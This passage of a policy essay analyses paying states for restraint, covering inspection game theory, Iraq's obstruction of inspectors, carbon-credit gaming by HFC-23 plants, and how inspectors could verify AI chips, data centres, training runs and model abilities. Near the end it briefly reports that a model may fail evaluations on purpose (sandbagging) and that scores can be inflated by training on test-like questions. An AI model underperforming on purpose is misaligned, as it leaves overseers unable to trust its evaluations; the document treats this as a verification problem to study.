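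Payment can also make a refusal more informative. An innocent government may refuse inspection because it does not want foreigners in a military site. Suppose that opening the site would cost an innocent state $50 million in lost secrets and a guilty one $2 billion. Without payment, both would refuse, so a refusal would not help to tell them apart. If the payer offered $100 million, only the innocent state would accept, so a refusal would be a sign of guilt. With an 80 per cent chance that the state was innocent, the payer would spend $80 million on average. However, it would be rewarding innocent states for having looked suspicious. An agreement that gave inspectors free access from the start could avoid this, if states were willing to sign it.

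### When doubt replaces weapons

A payer strong enough to force its way in might seem to have a better option than paying. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, showed that forced inspections can lead to more weapons. Their model has a big power that is known to have advanced weapons and a small power that starts without them. The big power belongs to one of three types, which the small power cannot observe:

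- A dove does not want to attack an unarmed small power.
- An opportunist would attack an unarmed small power, but not one that it believed to be an ordinary state with weapons.
- A hawk would attack in either case.

In the model, the small power is usually "normal" but has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists.

The big power first sends a cheap-talk message. The small power then decides whether to fund a weapons programme, which may fail. Only the small power learns whether the programme succeeded, and it then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

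Baliga and Sjöström found three equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the first, *full disclosure*, the big power always learns whether the small power is armed. Opportunists attack if it is unarmed, so the small power always tries to build weapons. In the second, *full ambiguity*, the small power never admits inspectors. Some opportunists hold back because the small power might be armed, and this protection makes a normal small power less likely to build weapons.

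Some invented numbers show the difference. The big power has a 30 per cent chance of being a dove, 60 per cent of being an opportunist and 10 per cent of being a hawk. If attacked, the small power loses 100 if it is unarmed and 20 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 22 and works half the time, and inspections cost almost nothing.

With full disclosure, a state that does not build has a 70 per cent chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 70. If it builds and succeeds, only hawks attack, and its expected loss is 2. If it builds and fails, its expected loss is still 70. Including the programme's cost, building leads to an expected loss of

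22 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 70 = 58,

so the state builds.

With full ambiguity, the chance of an attack, *q*, is the same whether or not the state is armed. Weapons only reduce the damage, by 80 if the programme works. Building is therefore worth its cost only if

½ × 80 × *q* > 22,

which means that *q* has to be above 55 per cent. If the big power knew that normal states never built, nearly every opportunist would attack and building would pay. If normal states always built, too many opportunists would hold back for building to be worth the cost. For suitable values of the big power's own gains and losses, the outcome is that a normal state builds about half the time and faces a 55 per cent chance of attack. Its expected loss falls from 58 to 55, and the chance that it ends up armed falls from 50 to about 25 per cent. Every type of big power can be better off too.

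A normal state with weapons might want to show them to deter opportunists, but in this equilibrium it keeps them secret. The big power would take the display as a sign that the state was crazy, and it might attack the state to keep the weapons from terrorists.

In the third equilibrium, the small power admits inspectors only after a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections. Opportunists who most need to know whether it is armed send this message, and the small power responds by building weapons and showing any that it obtains. Doves, hawks and the remaining opportunists send a conciliatory message, after which the small power is less likely to build and admits nobody. Hawks send it because they intend to attack anyway and prefer an unarmed target. This equilibrium breaks down if hawks are too common compared with doves, because the small power would no longer trust a conciliatory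 message.

These results depend on the cost of weapons. In the example, a normal state would not build at a cost of 40 even with full disclosure, so inspections would do no harm. At a cost of 10 it would build with or without disclosure, and opportunists would prefer to know the inspection result. Ambiguity helps everyone only at intermediate costs. The results also require that the big power cannot convincingly promise not to attack a state that inspectors find unarmed, and that the small power wants weapons mainly for defence, because secret weapons bring no prestige.

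Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, object that most models of this kind leave out deals in which a state accepts monitoring and is rewarded for not arming. If such a deal is available and the state trusts it, being found unarmed need not be dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström's result therefore applies better to inspections imposed by a threatening power than to deals in which a state voluntarily sells restraint.

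### Why did Iraq obstruct inspectors?

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. American investigators later concluded that it had no such weapons left by 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Iraq obstructed inspectors throughout this period. The United States took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding something, and invaded in 2003. There are three main explanations for Iraq's behaviour.

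Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq as an example of "deterrence by doubt". They cite an account in which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Iraq's public denials are consistent with this explanation, since a state that had the weapons would probably have denied it too. But doubt can also provoke an attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe a possible "tough dove", a leader who would leave an unarmed state alone but attack an armed one that might be crazy. American fears about Iraq in 2003 were closer to the tough dove's than to the opportunist's.

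In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq had no good way to admit what it had done. Admitting old lies could bring more punishment and made other countries less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leadership also had to rely on subordinates whose interests and information differed from its own, which made a consistent policy harder to carry out. This explanation holds even if Saddam did not want anyone to believe that Iraq was armed.

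The third explanation is that Iraq feared what inspectors would see besides weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Koblentz, point out that the United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but the searches could also reveal how his guards protected him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security.

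Almost every inspection visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. In recordings of meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. This is strong evidence that fear of exposure mattered, and that fear explains the pattern of refusals better than a general wish to seem armed. But because the same office protected Saddam and hid the weapons programmes, a refusal to open its files could have served either purpose. Iraq could also have had several motives at once, or its motives could have changed as its weapons disappeared.

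A payer would need to know why a government was refusing inspection. Money alone would not persuade a government to admit inspectors if it expected them to help overthrow it. A government that feared punishment for past lies would need some assurance, perhaps an amnesty, that it could safely correct its declaration. One that wanted to deter its enemies might need protection from them before it could risk showing that it was weak.

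### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's theory describes a trade-off between transparency and security in arms control deals that require inspections. Such a deal must give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep to it.

The first condition compares the reward that a state would lose with what it could gain by cheating. Let *S* be the value of the reward, *λ* the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that inspectors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded, *G* the gain from success and *k* the programme's cost. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the state complies if

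[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The term *λ* appears on the left because the model assumes that a successful programme becomes public immediately, so the state also loses the reward when the programme succeeds. With invented values of 100 for *S*, 10 per cent for *λ*, 600 for *G* and 5 for *k*, inspectors need at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each period. A deal is possible if the inspected state can safely allow the access needed for a 60 per cent chance. If access that gives more than a 40 per cent chance would reveal so much that the other side would exploit it, no level of access can satisfy both governments.

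In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and avoided war. They note that American investigators searched the country thoroughly after the invasion. By then, however, the regime had fallen and could no longer refuse. The argument also assumes that the United States would have accepted a disarmed Saddam, even though it was trying to remove him. If Saddam doubted this, he had less reason to expect a reward for openness.

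Careful design can sometimes reduce the trade-off. When American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, both sides rejected inspections that could happen anywhere and at any time, because these would have exposed too many secrets. The United States then developed a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. It could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Changes like this, together with a Soviet reassessment of the risks, made the 1987 treaty possible. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using an outside body that reports only whether a state is complying, provided that both sides trust it to keep everything else secret.

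Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little military equipment it had. It had promised to help protect France from a German attack, but its stocks had fallen to a level that the navy's leadership considered dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France might then have stopped relying on the promise. Britain therefore opposed the inspections that limits on land and air forces would have required. A state seeking payment for restraint could likewise want to keep inspectors out if they might discover that it had little to give up.

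## Can stricter checks make exaggeration worse?

Stricter checks may lead a state to acquire AI capacity that it would otherwise only have claimed to have. A government that fears inspectors will find less than it declared can keep them out, or it can acquire the missing capacity before they arrive. Stricter checks can also lead an honest government to overstate its capacity, or give an inflated figure undeserved credibility.

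### Padding the list to avoid a fine

A government may not know exactly how many chips its country has. Private companies own many of them, some are broken or in transit, and smuggled chips go unreported. Suppose the government has to declare a total. It receives *b* for each unit it declares, pays a fine of *u* for each undeclared unit that inspectors find, and pays a fine of *o* for each declared unit that is missing. Assume for now that inspectors find every error.

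Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that the true total is *r* or less. Declaring one more unit brings in *b* for certain. If the unit exists, the state also avoids the fine *u*, and if it does not, the state pays *o*. The state therefore keeps adding units until

*b* + *u*[1 − *F*(*r*)] = *oF*(*r*),

which means that

*F*(*r*) = (*u* + *b*) / (*u* + *o*).

Suppose the true total is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110, *b* is 2 and *o* is 4. With *u* at 6, the state wants an 80 per cent chance that the true total is no higher than its declaration, so it declares 106. If *u* rises to 16, the state declares 108. The higher fine cuts the average number of undeclared units from 0.4 to 0.1, but raises the average number of missing ones from 6.4 to 8.1.

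Having to surrender chips does not remove this effect. If the state also had to surrender chips worth 3 for each unit it declared, it would lose 1 per unit instead of earning 2. It would then declare 100, its best guess, at the lower fine and 105 at the higher one.

A state that knew its true total would not exaggerate it, because with *o* above *b* it would lose money on each invented unit. The harsher fine for hiding matters only to a state that is unsure of its total, and in the example it adds just 2 units to a total of about 100. A payer worried mainly about hidden chips might accept that increase.

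The danger is greater when *o* is no higher than *b*. The state then loses nothing by declaring the largest number that the agreement allows, even if it knows the truth. This can happen without any change in the official fines, because deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors notice missing units 15 per cent of the time, a fine of 10 for each missing unit amounts to an expected fine of only 1.5. An inspectorate that moved most of its staff from counting declared chips to searching for hidden ones could therefore make exaggeration profitable. A later section considers balancing the two fines as a possible remedy.

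### When inspectors vouch for the wrong number

Suppose a state declares 50 chips, and the payer thinks the state is equally likely to own 50 or 20. The payer would then pay for 35, the average. A search for undeclared chips would find none in either case, so a clean report should not change that amount. But if the payer treats the report as approval of the whole declaration, it will pay for 50, and a state that owns 20 will be paid more than if nobody had inspected it.

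A check on the declared chips has the opposite effect, even if it is unreliable. Suppose it exposes a false claim half the time. A state that passes is twice as likely to own 50 chips as 20, so the payer values its declaration at 40 chips. The exaggerating state receives payment for 40 chips if it passes and 20 if it fails. On average it is paid for 30 chips, compared with 35 without a check.

Certification therefore encourages exaggeration when the payer assumes the inspectors tested more than they did. An agreement can prolong that mistake by basing every later payment on a certified baseline. A payer that might have discounted a doubtful claim in the first year would then have to keep paying for it until the agreement ended. The inspectors might also be reluctant to reopen a figure they had approved.

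### Building in order to sell

In an earlier example, a state with 20 chips made money by borrowing 30 more and showing all 50 to inspectors. If inspectors learn to recognise borrowed chips, the state can show 50 only by buying 30 at a price of 3 each. The payment is only 2 per declared chip, so the state declares 20, and the stricter check prevents the exaggeration.

The payer might raise the payment to 4 to persuade a larger state to declare its hidden chips. That would make it profitable for the small state to buy more chips. If it can find only 30 for sale, it spends 90, receives an extra 120 and keeps the chips, because holding 50 is within the limit. The payer expected to spend 480 and remove 50 chips. It now spends 600, and the small state's purchases offset 30 of the 50 chips that the large state gives up.

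Under the stricter check, the payer has financed real computing capacity, which the small state will still have if the agreement collapses. If the check had been weaker, the state would have taken the money and returned the borrowed chips.

Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, found a related problem in a model of war. Two sides dispute a prize, and each secretly decides whether to pay for arms before they bargain. If their demands are incompatible, they fight and destroy part of the prize. An armed side can demand a larger share from an unarmed one. The cost discourages a side from arming, and so does the risk of meeting an armed opponent and having to fight.

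In an invented example, war destroys a fifth of the prize, an armed side beats an unarmed one seven times in eight, and arming uses up resources worth 14.6 per cent of the prize. Arming and staying unarmed are then equally attractive when an armed side faces a 54 per cent chance of war. Without peace talks, war breaks out whenever both sides are armed, so each side arms 54 per cent of the time. The chance of war is therefore 54 per cent of 54 per cent, or about 29 per cent.

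Now suppose that the two sides can talk before they bargain, and that talks settle one in ten disputes between armed sides. If each side still armed 54 per cent of the time, arming would be less risky and both would want to arm. The balance returns when each side arms 60 per cent of the time, because an armed side's risk of war is then 90 per cent of 60 per cent, which is 54 per cent again. The overall chance of war is 54 per cent of 60 per cent, or about 32 per cent. Talks make each dispute between armed sides less likely to end in war, but they lead to so many more of these disputes that there are more wars overall. Meirowitz and colleagues prove this for arming costs that are neither very low nor very high.

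They also describe a form of mediation that avoids the problem, based on work by the economist Roger Myerson. Each side privately reports its strength to a mediator, who then proposes a settlement. The mediator has no inside information, money or enforcement power, but can control what each side learns. An armed side sometimes does not find out that its opponent is weak, so it accepts less than it would otherwise demand. This reduces the reward for pretending to be strong, and therefore for becoming strong. The mediator aims only to settle the current dispute, but the best rules for doing so also keep arming as low as a mediator with these limits can.

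An organisation that arranged payments for restraint could similarly collect declarations in confidence and propose terms without telling each state what the others had. A large programme would then be less useful for bargaining. But Meirowitz and colleagues' model has no inspectors, and they leave the effect of inspections to future research. For AI, the model supports only the general point that improving the prospects of strong parties gives others a reason to become strong. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt partly replaces weapons, so disclosure can also give states a reason to arm.

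### When some falsification is worth tolerating

A payer can sometimes do better by tolerating some falsification than by preventing all of it. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems*, modelled an agent that can falsify private information at some cost. The payer can offer a contract under which no agent falsifies anything, but it may have to overpay agents for honesty. A contract that allows some falsification wastes resources but can still be cheaper for the payer.

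In an invented example, a large state will accept 10 to give up its programme, and a small one will accept 4. Their programmes have true sizes of 5 and 2, and making a programme look *x* units larger costs *x*²/2. If the payer offers 10 to any state whose programme appears to be size 5, the small state can spend 4.5 on exaggerating and keep 5.5. The payer therefore has to offer the small state 5.5 to reveal its true size, which brings the total payment to 15.5.

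Suppose the payer instead gives the higher payment only to a state that looks like a 6. The large state now has to exaggerate by 1, which costs 0.5, so the payer gives it 10.5. The small state would have to spend 8 to look like a 6 and would keep only 2.5, so it accepts the lower payment of 4. The total bill falls to 14.5, but one state now exaggerates, whereas neither did before.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about tests such as those for car emissions. In its model, the best test sets a higher standard than the tester needs, and qualified candidates who fall short of it cheat to meet it. Unless cheating is very expensive, the tester also has to pass some unqualified candidates to give them less reason to cheat. Technology that detects cheating helps most when cheating is cheap. If cheating costs nothing, the tester learns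 nothing useful without such technology.

How the state exaggerates determines whether a payer for AI restraint could tolerate this. If the large state spends its 0.5 on a mock data centre full of empty cabinets, the payer loses a little money. If it buys chips, the cheaper contract adds to the capacity the payer wanted to reduce.

### Plants that made waste in order to destroy it

The best evidence on building in order to sell comes from HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Some chemical plants produced it deliberately to earn carbon credits for burning it. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) report in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that a plant earned 11,700 credits under the Clean Development Mechanism for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed. China taxed the revenue at 65 per cent, but every eligible plant there still joined.

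The scheme's regulators foresaw the temptation and capped the credits. Under the rules that covered most of these emissions, a plant could earn credits for no more HCFC-22 than its highest annual output in the baseline years. The rules also capped the waste ratio used to calculate credits, which is the amount of HFC-23 made per tonne of HCFC-22, at the plant's lowest level in those years or 3 per cent, whichever was lower. Only plants that had operated for at least three baseline years could take part, so nobody could qualify by building a new factory. But the regulators announced the scheme in 2003 and included output from 2004 in the baseline. Munnings and colleagues cite work by Wara suggesting that plants used this time to raise their baselines.

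Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it than in periods when they could. The scheme's rules also appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants produced.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules, gives plant-level data from 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Most plants ran at or just above the waste ratio at which extra waste stopped earning credits, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants reached their annual output cap early and earned no credits for a whole monitoring period. During that period, both ran well below their usual waste ratio, one of them at 1.1 per cent. Another plant made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached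 its cap, then slowed down or closed, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

These comparisons are persuasive because they follow the same plants before and after their incentives changed. But only two plants had a full monitoring period without credits, and not every plant exploited the rules. Three sometimes ran below the waste ratio that would have earned them the most.

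Whether the scheme increased emissions overall is less clear. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. Some credits rewarded plants for destroying gas they would not otherwise have made. But the baselines were cautious and did not rise with demand for HCFC-22, so plants also destroyed gas without earning credits for it. The net effect depends on how much HFC-23 the plants would have emitted without the scheme. The figures below are in tonnes of HFC-23, out of 41,527 tonnes credited.

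| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited without a real reduction | Reduced without credit | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues think it likely that the two errors nearly cancelled out, as in the intermediate case. That case rests on one expert's estimate of how fast emissions at a single plant would have grown. Still, the case shows that a cautious baseline can protect a payer even if it does not stop exaggeration.

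### Russia removes the safeguards

Two Russian chemical sites provide a sharper test because they lost their caps while already earning credits. They belonged to Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for countries with their own emission targets, and earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another powerful greenhouse gas.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the three projects at these sites followed the Clean Development Mechanism's rules, including its caps, in 2008 and 2009, then switched to a method without caps in June 2011. Their reported waste rose abruptly from the second quarter of that year to levels without precedent at either site. The third project never had caps, and its waste also rose well above historical levels. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of useful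 product, not from higher production. At one plant, waste SF₆ rose from 2 per cent of useful output to 16.9 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

The projects received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of the credits issued to them for periods without caps. In the intermediate case for China and Mexico, where plants had caps, the equivalent share was about 14 per cent. The two estimates use different methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that caps limited the exaggeration. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports Kollmuss as saying that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the timing.

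Russian plants may have invented some of the reported increase in waste gas. In some periods, projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced. The SF₆ projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of emissions a year, although Russia's national inventory had shown no more than 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007. If the plants did invent part of the waste, the cause was weak checking, not a strict check that forced them to make real gas.

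The auditors' role shows the danger of certified baselines. According to the original documents for the two HFC-23 projects, the plants had burned some of the gas before the scheme began, which limited the reductions they could claim. According to the revised documents of 2011, the plants had burned none. One auditing firm confirmed the original account, and another confirmed the revised one.

### From making too much to reporting too little

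In December 2012, New Zealand stopped companies in its carbon market from using these credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. The Clean Development Mechanism's regulators also lowered the waste ratio they would normally credit, from 3 per cent to 1 per cent.

Governments later replaced payment with an obligation. Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, member states have had to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" since 2020. Destroying the gas now costs the plants money, and governments have reason to report low emissions.

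Atmospheric measurements suggest reported emissions are too low. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) calculated that measures announced by China and India should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but emissions rose. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) concluded that countries had destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported. Global emissions in 2023 were about 14,000 tonnes, five times what countries had been reporting, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. The head of the treaty's secretariat said the secretariat takes the reported amounts at face value.

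HFC-23 emissions did fall by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and nobody has shown that governments misreported deliberately. Other industrial sources may account for part of the gap between reported and actual emissions, although the 2024 study attributes only a small and very uncertain share to them. Even so, anyone paying for AI restraint would have to expect a similar pattern. Plants made too much of the gas when they could earn money by destroying it, and reported emissions were too low once destroying it became mandatory.

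### Would a state behave like a factory?

Governments had some influence over the plants' behaviour, and their incentives mattered too. Under Joint Implementation, a government had to cancel one of its emission allowances for each credit it issued, so issuing too many credits should have hurt the country. But several countries had far more allowances than they needed, and they issued about 95 per cent of the credits. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of all the scheme's credits probably represented no additional reduction in emissions.

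Nitric acid plants, which emit the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide, allow a rough comparison between governments. Belgium, Finland, France, Germany and Spain had no significant surplus of allowances, and their baselines were at most 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Bulgaria, Lithuania, Poland and Romania had large surpluses, and their baselines ranged from about 4 to 13 kilograms. This fits the idea that governments restrain exaggeration when they have to pay for it. But Sweden allowed high baselines even though it had no surplus, and weaker environmental rules in eastern Europe may explain some of the difference.

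A state's AI programme would be much harder to expand than a plant's output of waste. Managers could change the waste ratio by adjusting the production process, whereas a state would need scarce chips, electricity and engineers. Under favourable assumptions, the credits were also worth four to five times the cost of making HCFC-22, and few payers could offer several times the cost of a frontier data centre. The size of the factories' response is therefore a poor guide to how much a state would build.

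In one respect a state has more reason to build than a chemical plant had to produce HFC-23. The gas is of little use to most of the plants that make it, whereas chips can do useful work while negotiations continue and keep some of their value if the talks fail. A government that was already considering a data centre might need only a modest chance of payment to go ahead. Its rivals might respond by expanding their own programmes, a risk the chemical plants did not face.

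An AI agreement that recalculated its payments every year would also give governments time to learn what it rewarded. One chemical plant ran below the most profitable waste ratio in its first monitoring period and above it in every later one, perhaps because its managers had worked out what the rules rewarded.

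## What could inspectors of AI programmes check in each direction?

A chemical plant had one figure worth inflating, the amount of waste gas it made. A state selling restraint could misreport its chips, data centres, training runs, the abilities of its models, its researchers and their methods, or its plans. Researchers have proposed checks for most of these, but designed them almost entirely to detect hidden work. Whether a check would also expose exaggeration depends on how it operates.

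Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the IAEA. States would first declare, in confidence, which large computing clusters they own and how they have used them. Inspectors would then try to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work obeyed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
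- There are no undeclared clusters.

Inspectors can test whether a state's declaration is correct, by checking that the declared work took place, and whether it is complete, by looking for undeclared work and clusters. A state with something to hide needs to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by its weakest part. But a buyer who only wants to know whether a state trained the model it claims to have trained could skip the search for hidden clusters.

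Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

### Chips

Counting chips needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that if states let inspectors into their data centres, the inspectors could start at once by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This would show whether a state's declaration is correct for the sites it lists.

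If a state declared a large number of fake chips, inspectors could probably find at least one without examining every chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a related problem, in which a state tampers with devices that police the use of AI chips. They suggest closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices had been altered, this would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. The same method would have an over 99 per cent chance of finding a fake in a declared stockpile containing 5,000 fake chips, provided that close examination always revealed a fake.

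To check that a state has declared all its chips, most proposals would track chips from the factory. This is realistic because few companies make the key components. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need and one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. They think states could track new chips with today's methods.

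Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

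The same records limit exaggeration, but mainly when the claims are large. A country that claimed two million untraced chips would be claiming almost half of the world's untraced stock. A claim to 50,000 would easily be consistent with the records, and that many chips would be a substantial programme for most countries.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, a price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, that would be about 33,000 chips. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a server business in California. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

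These cases show how one false record can distort two national totals. If a seller records chips as delivered to Malaysia and they end up in China, Malaysia's stock looks too large and China's too small. A payer relying on sales records could then overpay Malaysia and miss hidden capacity in China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to detect such diversions but do not provide a way to do it. The cases concern private sellers accused of deceiving the United States, and they do not show that a government hid chips from inspectors.

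### Data centres and power supply

Satellites can reveal large data centres but often miss small ones, which look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. They cite a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The estimate rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

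How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The times below are based on the same assumed speed as the earlier example, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
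|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could help a great deal in checking a ceiling of 10²⁷, because a site too small to recognise in satellite images would take about eight years or longer to exceed it. With a ceiling of 10²⁴, such a site could exceed the limit within a month, even with only 1,000 chips. But a higher ceiling permits more capable models, and better algorithms will make the models below any fixed ceiling more capable over time.

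Satellites are less useful against exaggeration because they show a building and its cooling equipment but not what is inside, so a half-empty data centre may look the same as a full one. Inspectors could count the chips, and power meters could show whether anyone was using them. Whether a payer should care about idle chips depends on what it is buying. They are still dangerous if the owner could switch them on at short notice, but they may also be a sign that the state lacks the engineers or customers to use them.

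Requests for electricity are weaker evidence than electricity use. In Ohio, data centre developers signed contracts for less than a fifth of the power that the utility said they had requested. A payer that used the original requests as a baseline would have paid for a lot of capacity that nobody was prepared to finance.

### Training runs

A developer can describe a training run accurately and still give a false impression of its whole programme. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, reportedly trained for less than $6 million. The news helped cut Nvidia's market value by about $589 billion in one day (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). The news also started an argument about how much hardware DeepSeek really had.

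The reported cost could not settle that argument. Scher and colleagues put R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rate assumed above, this would take 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million if each chip-hour cost $2. A company could do the work in two months with 2,000 chips, or in just over two days with 50,000. Even a correct figure for one run might therefore make a developer's methods seem more efficient and its chip stock smaller than they are, because it leaves out failed experiments and chips used for other work.

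Inspectors could test a claim about a training run by repeating part of it. The developer would hand over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Inspectors would rerun random segments on chips that both sides trusted and check whether the results roughly matched. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might invent records for a computation it never performed, and that tests to catch this need more research. This is the central problem for a payer, since a state may want credit for a model it never trained.

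Inspectors could look for undeclared work on a known cluster by adding up the declared work and comparing it with the cluster's total activity. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 24 hours, which makes 240,000 chip-hours. The state declares one job of 200,000 chip-hours and says the chips were idle for the rest. Power meters confirm that the chips were active for 200,000 chip-hours, but when inspectors repeat a sample of the job, they find that the whole job should have taken only 140,000. The other 60,000 could have gone into undeclared work.

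In this case, the state has concealed one job by overstating another. Inspectors looking for the hidden work have to check whether the declared job was as large as the state said. They would make the same check if they suspected the state of inflating its programme to be paid more for restraint. If the job was smaller than declared, they would still need to find out whether the missing hours went into secret work, inefficient code or nothing.

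The method has limited precision. If power meters were accurate to within 5 per cent, a state with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them without inspectors noticing. In three months, those 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues accept that such checks suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. They designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

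*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking a cluster's traffic instead. A device would make timestamped digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, without revealing the data. If inspectors later asked about a period, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. This could help show that the operator had declared all the work done at one site, but the paper explicitly leaves out the problem of undeclared sites.

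### The abilities of finished models

A high test score shows that a state has access to a capable model, but the state may not have trained it. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, because its developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A state could present a lightly altered copy as its own work and get a genuine test score without having a frontier programme. A payer would therefore need to see training records as well as scores.

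States could also show inspectors one model and use another. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could confirm that the model they tested was the one the state had trained or deployed, without being able to copy it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

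Even when inspectors test the right model, its score may be too high or too low. A developer can raise the score by training the model on questions like those in the test, so *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises governments to keep parts of their tests secret. Secrecy does less to stop a model from failing on purpose, known as sandbagging, which the paper lists among the open-ended challenges in testing models. As with the piano test, a high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one.

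### Researchers and methods

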